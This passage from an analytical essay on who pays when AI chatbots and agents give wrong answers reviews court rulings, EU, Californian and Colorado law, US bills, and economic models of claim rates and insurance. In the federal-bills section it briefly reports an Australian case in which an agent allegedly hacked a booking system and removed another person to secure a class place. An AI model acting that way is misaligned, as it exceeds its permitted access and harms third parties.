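The evidence that persuaded the Hangzhou court also fits Grady's observation that courts find equipment easier to judge than attention. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, lists completed security filings and several layers of safeguards as further points in the company's favour. A company can document these durable precautions once. Neither account mentions an error rate or anyone reading conversations to find mistakes. According to CTILS, the court expected reliability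 to reach the market average, which gives a company that is already average no legal reason to improve.

The court would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. Chinese courts have also ruled against AI companies that lacked reasonable controls. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, cites copyright cases about the character Ultraman, in which platforms let users upload images to train models that then produced lookalikes.

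### Control over an answer and control over a system

The German and Chinese courts disagreed about how much control a company has over its chatbot. The Hangzhou court treated the company's inability to foresee individual answers as a reason against strict liability. In Hamm, the clinic argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, but the court thought the clinic had enough control because it could set the chatbot's instructions and filters.

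Both courts described the technology fairly. A company cannot choose each answer, but it can change how often the answers are wrong, and that is enough for a liability rule to affect reliability. In the support-agent example, testing halves the number of customers who get a wrong answer next year, even though the deployer cannot predict which customers they will be. Limited control over individual answers is therefore a weak argument against strict liability as an incentive, although it may affect whether people think liability is fair.

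The range of questions each chatbot has to answer is a better reason for treating the two companies differently. The Hangzhou app has to answer questions about any university, and CTILS reports that the court considered reviewing all such answers technically unrealistic. The clinic's chatbot had to answer questions about only a handful of doctors. A Chinese shop whose agent misstated the shop's refund policy would find it harder to argue that the question was unforeseeable, even under the Hangzhou court's fault rule.

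### What a warning is worth

Warnings helped the company in Hangzhou, where they were part of the care it had to take, but the German courts gave no weight to similar arguments. The clinic claimed that people know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles. The Hamm court found no basis for this claim and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if it believed its customers distrusted such answers.

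Google argued that users could check a summary by following its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court replied that people are normally responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. The summary was also understandable on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

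The Hamburg court thought users would give Grok's answers more weight because Grok presented them as based on facts, and this counted against the company. A company that advertises its agent's accuracy may find it hard to argue later that nobody should have believed the agent.

Air Canada had no warning to rely on, but its chatbot's answer linked to the correct page. A customer about to spend more than C$1,600 might sensibly have taken a minute to read it. But a customer who noticed the contradiction would not have known which version was right and would have had to ask the airline again. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text. The tribunal rejected that defence for lack of proof, so the decision does not settle what effect a well-drafted disclaimer would have.

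The different results make more sense given who had the right answer. The user in Hangzhou could check a claim about a university with the university, and eventually did. Moffatt was already asking Air Canada about its own policy, and the clinic's visitors were asking the clinic about its own doctors. A warning to check elsewhere is far less useful to people who, like them, have already gone to the best source.

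If courts accepted a general notice as sufficient care, deployers could avoid liability at very little cost. The deployer in the support-agent example could post a notice and stop monitoring, leaving its customers to bear the losses. The Hangzhou court did not accept a notice alone, since it also required reasonable technology. But a prominent notice still counts in a deployer's favour under the ruling, so a deployer might reasonably post one before paying anyone to read conversations.

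### Orders to stop and orders to pay

Only Moffatt received damages. The three German courts issued injunctions forbidding companies to repeat particular statements. In June 2026, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the Hamm judgment as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed, and DLA Piper described it as on appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was also set to appeal.

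| Defendant | Role | Result | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Deployer | C$812.02, which the airline said it would pay | Wrote in February 2023 that it had noted the error for an update; seemed to have switched the chatbot off after the ruling |
| Aesthetify | Deployer | Injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, plus €260 in warning costs | Switched the chatbot off after the warning letter, then added an instruction and a word filter |
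| Google | Developer | Interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per breach | The disputed summaries no longer appeared by the time of the ruling |
| xAI | Developer | Interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per breach | No known change |
| Chinese chatbot company | Developer | Claim dismissed, final | No known change |

An injunction can give a deployer a much stronger incentive than damages, but only to prevent the statement it forbids. Suppose a support agent would repeat one false statement 20 times a year, costing customers $4,000, and a filter that reliably stopped it would cost $10,000. A deployer that only had to pay for the harm would leave the filter out. If a court had forbidden the statement and could impose a $50,000 fine for each repetition, the deployer would install the filter, but the injunction would not cover the agent's other 2,980 errors. The incentive to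 prevent the forbidden statement is far stronger than the financial harm warrants, though a false claim about a surgeon's training can do harm that isn't measured by financial losses.

Injunctions also give companies limited reason to look for errors before anyone complains. If the clinic had accepted the association's demands immediately, it would have paid €260, added the filter, and promised not to repeat the statements, with a penalty if it did. A serious testing programme would probably have cost more. Companies that wait for complaints also risk bad publicity, but only for errors that someone notices.

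Another weakness is that when a court forbids particular words, the easiest way for a company to comply is to make its agent less informative. The clinic did this with a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist, and its chatbot now gives a neutral reply to questions containing that word. But the clinic had advertised that other doctors who worked or had worked there were qualified specialists, and the filter would presumably stop the chatbot from giving patients that true information too.

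The injunction does not depend on fault, but care may still matter if the chatbot repeats a forbidden statement, because the Hamm court threatened fines only for culpable breaches. A clinic with a well-tested filter might avoid a fine if the filter failed in an unexpected way.

### How much the cases reveal about reliability

Most of the known changes came before the rulings. The clinic acted on a warning letter 13 months before it lost in court. The disputed Google summaries had disappeared by the time of the judgment, which Google attributed to a revision by machine learning, and a later summary included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The Munich court issued the injunction anyway, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that the old statements would return. A complaint backed by the threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the judgment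 that follows, but the companies might have corrected such embarrassing errors without a legal threat.

None of the five decisions reports how often the chatbot was wrong before or after the dispute. If Air Canada switched its chatbot off because of the ruling, it reduced its activity level rather than making the chatbot more reliable. Whether customers benefited depends on what replaced the chatbot.

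Five cases are also very few, and disputes that settle produce no ruling. The Air Canada decision came from a small-claims tribunal that cannot bind other courts. *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *National*, predicts that the real rules on AI liability will come from elsewhere. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision, although a California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A larger test may come in Ontario, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that, according to Schneier, falsely identified him as a sex offender.

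The advice law firms drew from the cases gives a small clue to how companies might respond. After the Hamm and Air Canada decisions, DLA Piper stressed testing, monitoring and auditing. Härting, a German firm writing about the Hamm injunction, considered it virtually impossible to foresee every answer and urged companies to act swiftly once a complaint arrives. After the Hangzhou ruling, Liang recommended what she calls a litigation-ready compliance record, with incident logs, consistent labels and saved versions of every warning. This advice roughly fits the theory, which predicts that companies have reason to prevent errors if they expect to pay for them, to fix errors quickly if they face injunctions, and to collect proof of their care if it lets them escape liability.

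## The rules deployers face in late 2026

None of the main new laws in the European Union, California or Colorado makes a deployer pay for every harmful error its AI agent makes. The EU comes closest, with strict liability for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but this usually applies to a deployer only if it counts as the manufacturer or importer of a defective product. California keeps negligence as its general rule. Colorado divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases, which loosely resembles putting the loss on whoever could have prevented it. If an agent gives a wrong answer about a refund, its deployer mostly still faces older contract and negligence rules.

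### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. An agent already in use by then stays under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies it.

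Software counts as a product, including an AI system that runs in the cloud. If a defect causes damage, the manufacturer pays however careful it was. Four kinds of company can count as the manufacturer:

- one that develops a product, even if only for its own use
- one that has someone else design or make the product
- one that puts its own name on the product and so presents itself as the manufacturer
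- one that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service

A shop that builds a support agent on a rented model is therefore the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer is a component manufacturer. The clinic in the Hamm case, whose contractor built its chatbot, would probably count as a manufacturer too. A shop that rents a finished agent and leaves the vendor's name on it probably would not.

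Product safety rules sometimes define a substantial modification. Where they don't, a change must meet two conditions to count as substantial. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. A garden centre that loads its refund policy into a general support agent meets neither condition. Letting the agent advise customers on mixing pesticides may meet both, in which case the garden centre would be liable as a manufacturer unless it proved that the harm came from a part of the agent it had not changed.

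These definitions give deployers a good reason to keep an agent within its planned uses, but also a reason to leave the design to the vendor, even where the deployer could prevent errors more cheaply. A shop that only passes on an EU vendor's product is at most a distributor, which can usually avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. A shop that brings a product in from outside the EU may be strictly liable as its importer.

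### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations might pass that test, so even a manufacturer may not have to pay for every harmful error. But warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour.

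The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Its own ignorance does not excuse it, so it gains little by avoiding tests. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if:

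- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

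The presumption about obvious malfunctions resembles the rule Ramakrishnan proposes, but to rebut it a company has to show that the product was not defective, not just that the company was careful. The disclosure rule covers only evidence the company still has, so a deployer that deletes its chats after a day may have nothing to disclose. A missing logging function leads to a presumption of defect only if another law requires that function.

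### Why Moffatt's loss falls outside the directive

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. Compensation includes the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not qualify by itself.

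A European passenger who lost only money, as Jake Moffatt did, would have no claim under the directive, even against an airline that built its own chatbot. The passenger would have to rely on national contract law or prove that the airline was careless. The directive therefore adds nothing to the deployer's expected costs in the support-agent example, where all the harm is financial.

Suppose a furniture shop's agent tells one customer that a shelf bracket holds 80 kg when it holds only 30 kg, and tells another that the shop's 30-day return period is 60 days. If the shelf falls and injures the first customer, the shop may be strictly liable. The second customer, who loses $200, needs a different legal basis for a claim.

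Even the injured customer might lose, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The shop could compare the answer to a mistake in an e-book, and the customer would argue that the software itself was defective. The customer would have a clearer case if the agent had done something harmful, such as deleting private photos uploaded for a warranty claim.

### The EU proposal that would have covered financial loss

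The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness led to the AI system's harmful output once the claimant had proved the carelessness. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

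The presumption could have mattered a great deal to a deployer that dropped monitoring, because customers often cannot show that monitoring would have caught their particular error. But the deployer could have tried to rebut the presumption with its overall error figures, so the proposal might not have solved this problem.

### Oversight duties under the AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act directly regulates companies that deploy high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These companies must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

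These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Once the duties apply, regulators will be able to fine a deployer that neglects oversight even if nobody has proved a loss. That gives companies a reason to monitor their agents even when no customer would sue. But a regulator can check a reviewer's training certificate more easily than whether the reviewer pays attention, so a company could still comply on paper while its staff miss errors.

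Most shops' support agents are not high-risk, so these duties will not apply to them. Axios notes that regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. Customers who see such a disclosure know they are talking to a machine, but disclosure does little to make the machine's answers more reliable.

### California removes one excuse

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the resulting *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

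An airline in California therefore could not argue, as Air Canada seemed to, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the law expressly preserves its right to argue that the error was unforeseeable, that the chatbot's answer did not cause the loss, or that the developer or customer shared the blame. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that an earlier version might exclude these arguments.

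*AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that earlier version, describes negligence as the general rule and explains that customers must still prove every part of their claim. The committee knew of no defendant that had successfully used the autonomy defence.

AB 316 therefore probably changes deployers' incentives very little. In the support-agent example, suppose a careless deployer has to pay for every error unless the autonomy defence succeeds. The defence would have to succeed about 73% of the time before taking no care became cheaper for the deployer. AB 316 removes the defence, but a deployer that already tests and monitors still owes nothing for the remaining 3,000 errors.

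Comparative fault could matter more. AB 316 doesn't stop a jury from shifting blame from the AI system to the customer, as some mock jurors did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. A deployer that expects this has slightly less reason to prevent errors.

### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's original AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to adopt a risk management policy, assess each system's impact before using it and, in some cases, review its performance every year. The state replaced that act in May 2026, before it took effect, and dropped all three requirements, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

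The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions in seven areas, including jobs, loans, insurance, housing and healthcare. Deployers must tell people that they use automated technology in such decisions. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and must offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not default to the system's output.

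This standard demands much more than a log entry reading "approved by staff", but the review happens only if the person asks for it after the decision. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly rejects 500 loan applicants a year, one in five asks for a review, and each review costs $30. The reviews cost the bank $3,000 a year, which gives it little reason to pay for better testing, although it may also care about the lost business.

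If someone sues over a discriminatory decision, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. An employer that uses a CV-sorting tool to set salaries, for example, may have to bear the developer's share as well. The companies generally cannot shift liability for their own discrimination by contract, though they can insure against it.

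Each company's share of the loss depends on how both behaved, so a deployer that ignores complaints about biased rejections can expect to pay a larger share than one that investigates them. Dividing the loss can weaken both companies' incentives, but this rule gives them more reason to be careful than a fixed 50–50 split would, as long as courts can tell what each company did.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duties to notify, explain and review. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Some deployers may therefore wait for a warning before they comply. Arnold & Porter add that the Federal Trade Commission has suggested federal law may override the Colorado act.

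The act doesn't cover most support agents. It excludes customer-service triage and chatbots that only give information or recommendations, provided that nobody intends or markets them for the covered decisions and a usage policy forbids that use.

### The same error in different places

The table compares the rules for deployers that use an agent as its developer intended. "Ordinary law" means contract law and negligence.

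| Agent's error | EU, deployer built the agent | EU, deployer rents a finished agent from an EU vendor | California | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the wrong refund deadline, costing a customer $200 | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Ordinary law, without the autonomy defence | Ordinary law |
| Deletes a customer's private photos | Strict liability if the agent was defective | Ordinary law, while the manufacturer is strictly liable for a defect | Ordinary law, without the autonomy defence | Ordinary law |
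| Rejects a loan applicant because of ethnicity | Discrimination law, with AI Act oversight duties from December 2027 | Discrimination law, with AI Act oversight duties from December 2027 | Discrimination law, without the autonomy defence | Discrimination law, with damages divided by relative fault |

The rules differ most in the case of the deleted photos. Suppose two EU shops test and monitor their agents equally well, and the same defect causes each agent to delete the same customer's photos. The shop that built its agent has to pay for the loss, but the shop that rented one may owe nothing, leaving the customer to claim from the vendor. In California, both shops could avoid liability if a court found their care adequate and no contract made them responsible.

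Ordinary law is sometimes strict. The tribunal in Moffatt found carelessness without evidence about testing, and the Hamm court issued an injunction without requiring fault. But a shop in the EU that has money for only one more safeguard now has a legal reason to spend it on protecting customers' photos rather than preventing refund errors, even if refund errors cost customers more in total.

### Federal bills that mostly target developers

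The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would go furthest in moving liability from deployers to developers. A developer would pay for harm from careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also pay for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it had taken all possible care. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover a loss like Moffatt's.

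Under the bill, a deployer would be liable in the same way only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer was part of the case and able to pay. This makes some sense when a model invents a refund policy, because the developer may be able to prevent that most cheaply. But if a shop supplies an outdated policy page, the developer's product may not be defective, and the shop has not modified or misused it. The customer might then have no claim against either company.

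If this were the only source of liability, the deployer in the support-agent example would save money by taking no care. State negligence law might still give it a reason to test and monitor because, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. The bill would also make a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, which would give deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay.

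A newer bill would apply more directly to deployers, but only for hacking. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The bill would give companies a strong reason to limit what their agents can access, but no reason to correct a wrong refund deadline. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

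Other proposals focus on developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a draft plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the override covered AB 316 and Colorado's act, deployers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

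Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress does not pass before the new session starts in January 2027. Democrats, who will then control both houses, are preparing their own bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

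## Losses nobody claims and deployers who cannot pay

Liability makes a deployer more careful only if the deployer expects to pay. It may not expect to if customers don't claim their losses or if it doesn't have enough money to cover them. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) treats these as separate problems. A "disappearing" defendant never has to answer for the harm in court, perhaps because the victim cannot prove what caused the loss or because suing would cost more than the victim could recover. A "judgment-proof" defendant loses the case but cannot pay the full damages.

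### How many losses customers need to claim

The claim rate is the share of the total loss for which the deployer actually has to pay. If the claim rate is a, a strictly liable deployer in the support-agent example has these yearly costs, in millions of dollars:

- no care: 2.0a
- testing: 0.3 + 1.0a
- testing and monitoring: 0.55 + 0.6a

Testing costs 0.3 and saves 1.0a in damages, where a is the claim rate, so it pays for itself only if the claim rate is at least 30%. Monitoring costs another 0.25 and saves 0.4a, so it pays for itself only if the claim rate is at least 62.5%.

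Under negligence, a deployer that tests and monitors spends 0.55 and is not liable for errors. If a careless deployer has to pay for every error that customers claim for, taking no care costs 2.0a, where a is the claim rate. This is less than 0.55 only when a is below 27.5%. Testing alone costs 0.3 + 1.0a, which is less than 0.55 only when a is below 25%. The deployer therefore tests and monitors as long as the claim rate is at least 27.5%.

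This advantage disappears if, as Grady and Kahan argued, a careless deployer pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. Taking no care then costs 1.4a, and testing alone costs 0.3 + 0.4a. The deployer's saving from monitoring is again 0.4a, so the threshold returns to 62.5%. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove that, in general, this version of negligence leads to exactly the same care as strict liability when some losses go unclaimed.

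| Claim rate | Harmful errors a year, strict liability | Negligence, deployer pays for every error | Negligence, deployer pays only for extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 40% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Raising the claim rate from 20% to 70% prevents 7,000 errors a year under all three rules, while choosing the best rule at a claim rate of 40% prevents 2,000. The choice of rule matters as much as enforcement only at claim rates between 27.5% and 30%, where a deployer takes no care under strict liability but still tests and monitors under the stronger version of negligence.

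The table overstates the incentive that negligence creates, because it assumes the same claim rate under every rule, and customers who have to prove carelessness will probably claim less often. If the claim rate were 50% under strict liability but 25% under negligence, a strictly liable deployer would test its agent, while one liable only for negligence would do nothing.

Unclaimed losses also weaken the activity-level argument for strict liability. The agent that saves $900,000 in staff costs isn't worth using even with the best care. But at a claim rate of 50%, a strictly liable deployer would spend $300,000 on testing, pay $500,000 in damages and keep $100,000, so it would still use the agent. Its customers would bear the other $500,000 in losses.

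### How often people pursue small losses

*Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the UK's competition authority, estimated that British consumers had about 295 million problems with purchases in the year to spring 2024. The median loss was £32, including the value of the time people spent on the problem. Consumers took no action in 22% of cases. Common reasons were that the problem didn't seem serious enough (27% of those cases) and that success seemed unlikely (21%).

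About 52% of all the problems ended well for the consumer, who generally got what they had asked for or more. With a 52% claim rate in the support-agent example, strict liability would lead the deployer to test its agent but not to monitor it.

The real claim rate for an agent's wrong answers is probably lower. The survey covers only problems that people noticed, and a good outcome could be an apology or an explanation instead of money. Consumer Scotland, a public body, reports that even when Scottish consumers act, they get no financial compensation or less than they requested in about half of incidents. But customers may pursue a $200 loss more often, because it is several times the survey's median.

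In New Zealand, three-quarters of the consumers who acted on a problem reached a resolution, according to *Consumer Survey highlights need to turn awareness into action* (2026), a survey summary by the business ministry, MBIE. But many people may not know when they have a claim. For the full survey, *New Zealand Consumer Survey 2026*, Dudding, Moselen and colleagues (2026) asked 3,600 people ten questions about consumer rights. Only 13% answered seven or more correctly, down from 21% in 2024.

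Pursuing a complaint also takes time. Irish Farmers Journal's *CCPC calls for stronger penalties and reform* reports that 41% of one group of callers to Ireland's consumer agency still had their problem a month later, according to the agency's follow-up calls. The agency also referred 10,297 people to the small claims court, which hears claims only up to €2,000, but they may not all have filed claims.

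Addario and colleagues found that younger people and people in financial difficulty were more likely to have problems and less likely to act on them. A deployer that uses complaint counts to decide which faults to fix will therefore tend to neglect those that affect these customers.

### Making deployers pay for unclaimed losses

A court can make up for unclaimed losses by dividing the damages by the claim rate. If customers claim for one loss in four, the court awards four times the harm on each claim. In the support-agent example, a strictly liable deployer that tests and monitors then pays $800 on each of 750 claims, for a total of $600,000, which equals the full harm from its 3,000 errors.

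Larger awards also attract more claims. If the prospect of $800 raised the claim rate to 50%, the deployer would pay twice the harm on average and would buy human review that costs more than it saves. Courts would struggle to find the right multiplier because they never see the customers who don't claim. Under negligence, the multiplier can be less exact. At a claim rate of 10%, tripling the damages is enough to make due care worthwhile if a careless deployer pays for every claimed error, and multiplying them by ten doesn't cause overspending on care as long as the court has set due care correctly.

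Statutory damages are fixed sums that customers can claim without proving how much they lost. In the example, damages of $500 per claim would make the deployer's average payment per error equal the average harm only if 40% of customers claimed. A fixed sum would also give the deployer as much reason to prevent a $20 error as a $2,000 one.

Class actions combine many small claims, so a lawyer who would refuse a $200 case might take one worth $600,000. They work best when a single fault harms everyone in the same way, such as when an agent gives every customer the same wrong refund deadline. If 3,000 customers receive different wrong answers, each answer needs its own evidence.

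Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that for each dollar victims of product accidents receive through the liability system, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. At that price, having every harmed customer make a claim would be wasteful in the support-agent example. Raising the claim rate from 40% to 65% under strict liability would lead the deployer to monitor the agent, and its total damages would fall from $400,000 to $390,000. Raising the rate further to 100% would add $210,000 in damages, and at least as much in legal costs, without preventing another error. It would still compensate more customers and make the deployer bear more of the cost of using the agent.

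Consumer associations can question a chatbot themselves, so they can find errors that no customer has noticed. But they often win only an order to stop, as in the Hamm case, and such an order leaves the claim rate unchanged.

A regulator could charge for the harm directly. If it checked a random 10,000 of the year's million conversations at 50 cents each, it would spend $5,000 and find about 30 harmful errors. That would imply about 3,000 errors in total and a charge of $600,000, minus whatever customers had already recovered. The estimate would usually fall between about 1,900 and 4,100 errors, and overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out over the years. Ordinary fines aren't set this way, and *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) repeats a standard criticism that they tend not to match the losses a violation caused.

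A deployer can compensate customers most cheaply by refunding them without waiting for claims, since its logs record who received the wrong answer. But a duty to refund every customer it finds can discourage it from looking. At a claim rate of 70%, a strictly liable deployer monitors because monitoring and the remaining damages cost it $670,000, compared with $700,000 in damages if it only tests. Suppose monitoring also identified 2,000 of the 3,000 customers who were still misled, and the deployer had to refund all 2,000. Its total cost with monitoring would rise to $790,000, so it would stop monitoring. Automatic refunds therefore need a separate duty to search for errors, or a regulator that searches for them.

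### Whether reputation can do the same job

Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability adds little safety for many widely sold products because companies already fear losing sales and have to follow safety regulations. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after its contaminated juice killed one person and made 60 others ill in 1996. Audi's American car sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration in the 1980s, although a government study later attributed the problem to the drivers. The Audi case also shows that reputation is an imperfect incentive, because customers respond to the harm they believe a company did.

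Polinsky and Shavell accept that losses affect sales much less when they are small, rare, hidden or hard to trace to the product. Wrong answers about refunds often cause losses like these, so Polinsky and Shavell's argument gives little reason to rely on reputation to keep support agents accurate.

Reputation can still lower the claim rate needed to make deployers invest in reliability. In the support-agent example, monitoring costs $125 for each error it prevents, so a strictly liable deployer monitors only if an error costs it at least that much in damages and lost business combined. If one in four misled customers discovers the mistake and leaves, and the deployer loses $100 in future profit each time, each error costs it an average of $25 in lost business. Damages then need to average only $100 per error, which requires a claim rate of 50% instead of 62.5%. The claim rate needed to justify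 testing falls from 30% to 17.5%.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that the market often reacts too late. For example, defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. The two also argue that lawsuits uncover dangers and bring them into the news, so concern for reputation would be a weaker incentive without liability. They cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, based on interviews with executives of large firms, which found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did. It also found that companies often could not learn from liability what to change.

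Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They add that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates, and ignore its legal costs. They accept that lawsuits can reveal dangers but think problems with widely sold products will probably become known anyway.

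That last point is less convincing for chatbots. A million private conversations can contain thousands of errors that no journalist or regulator sees, and Moffatt's award of a few hundred dollars drew far more attention to Air Canada's chatbot than the original mistake had. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers have also helped start car recalls. Lawsuits and reputation therefore seem to reinforce each other, although the news is unlikely to cover the hundredth wrong answer about a refund. Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability when a company harms strangers, because they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

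### When one failure costs more than the company owns

Most deployers can pay for occasional refund errors. The judgment-proof problem arises when a single failure could cost more than the company owns. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

A small payments company might use an agent to move clients' money, with a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs clients $10 million. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. Expected annual harm would fall from $100,000 to $20,000, so the safeguard is worth buying.

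A strictly liable company with assets of y has an expected cost of 0.01y without the safeguard and $60,000 + 0.002y with it. It buys the safeguard only if 0.008y is at least $60,000, so it needs assets of at least $7.5 million. Under negligence, the safeguard frees the company from liability, so it compares $60,000 with 0.01y and needs only $6 million. Shavell shows more generally that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence. But if a careless company pays only for failures that the safeguard would have prevented, the threshold is again $7.5 million.

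Some safeguards reduce the size of a failure instead of its probability. Suppose a limit on transfers costs $60,000 a year and cuts the loss from $10 million to $2 million, but leaves the chance of failure at 1%. A strictly liable company with $1.5 million in assets gains nothing from the limit, because either loss would bankrupt it.

| What the safeguard does | Assets needed, strict liability | Negligence, company pays for all harm | Negligence, company pays only for extra harm |
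|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.2% | $7.5 million | $6 million | $7.5 million |
| Cuts the loss from $10 million to $2 million | $8 million | $6 million | $6 million |

In the second row, limiting damages to the extra harm makes no difference, because that harm is $8 million and the company can pay only $6 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's model likewise shows that, under either version of the rule, negligence helps with precautions that limit the size of a loss.

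These figures don't account for the fact that money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims, which makes care slightly cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this effect can even lead to too much care under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, which revisits Shavell's analysis, finds that strict liability can induce more care than negligence when care costs money. The effect is tiny in this example because a 0.2% chance of saving $60,000 is worth only $120.

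Companies with few assets also have too much incentive to use risky agents. A strictly liable company with $500,000 expects to pay only $5,000 a year for a risk that costs its clients $100,000. A larger company could limit its liability in the same way by putting its agent in a subsidiary with little money. Shavell suggests also holding parent companies and others who control the risk liable, which would remove much of this advantage.

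The law could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. But a $10 million minimum would exclude a company that could easily afford the annual cost of $80,000 for the first safeguard and the remaining risk. A regulator that knew which safeguard to require could mandate it directly, but the company would still not pay for the remaining harm and might use the agent too much.

### How insurance changes the incentive

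Compulsory insurance can solve both problems if the insurer can see how careful the company is. For $10 million of cover, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $20,000 with the first safeguard and $100,000 without it. Spending $60,000 on the safeguard would therefore save the company $80,000 in premiums, even if it owns only $500,000. The company also pays for the whole remaining risk through its premium, so it uses the agent only if the benefits justify the cost.

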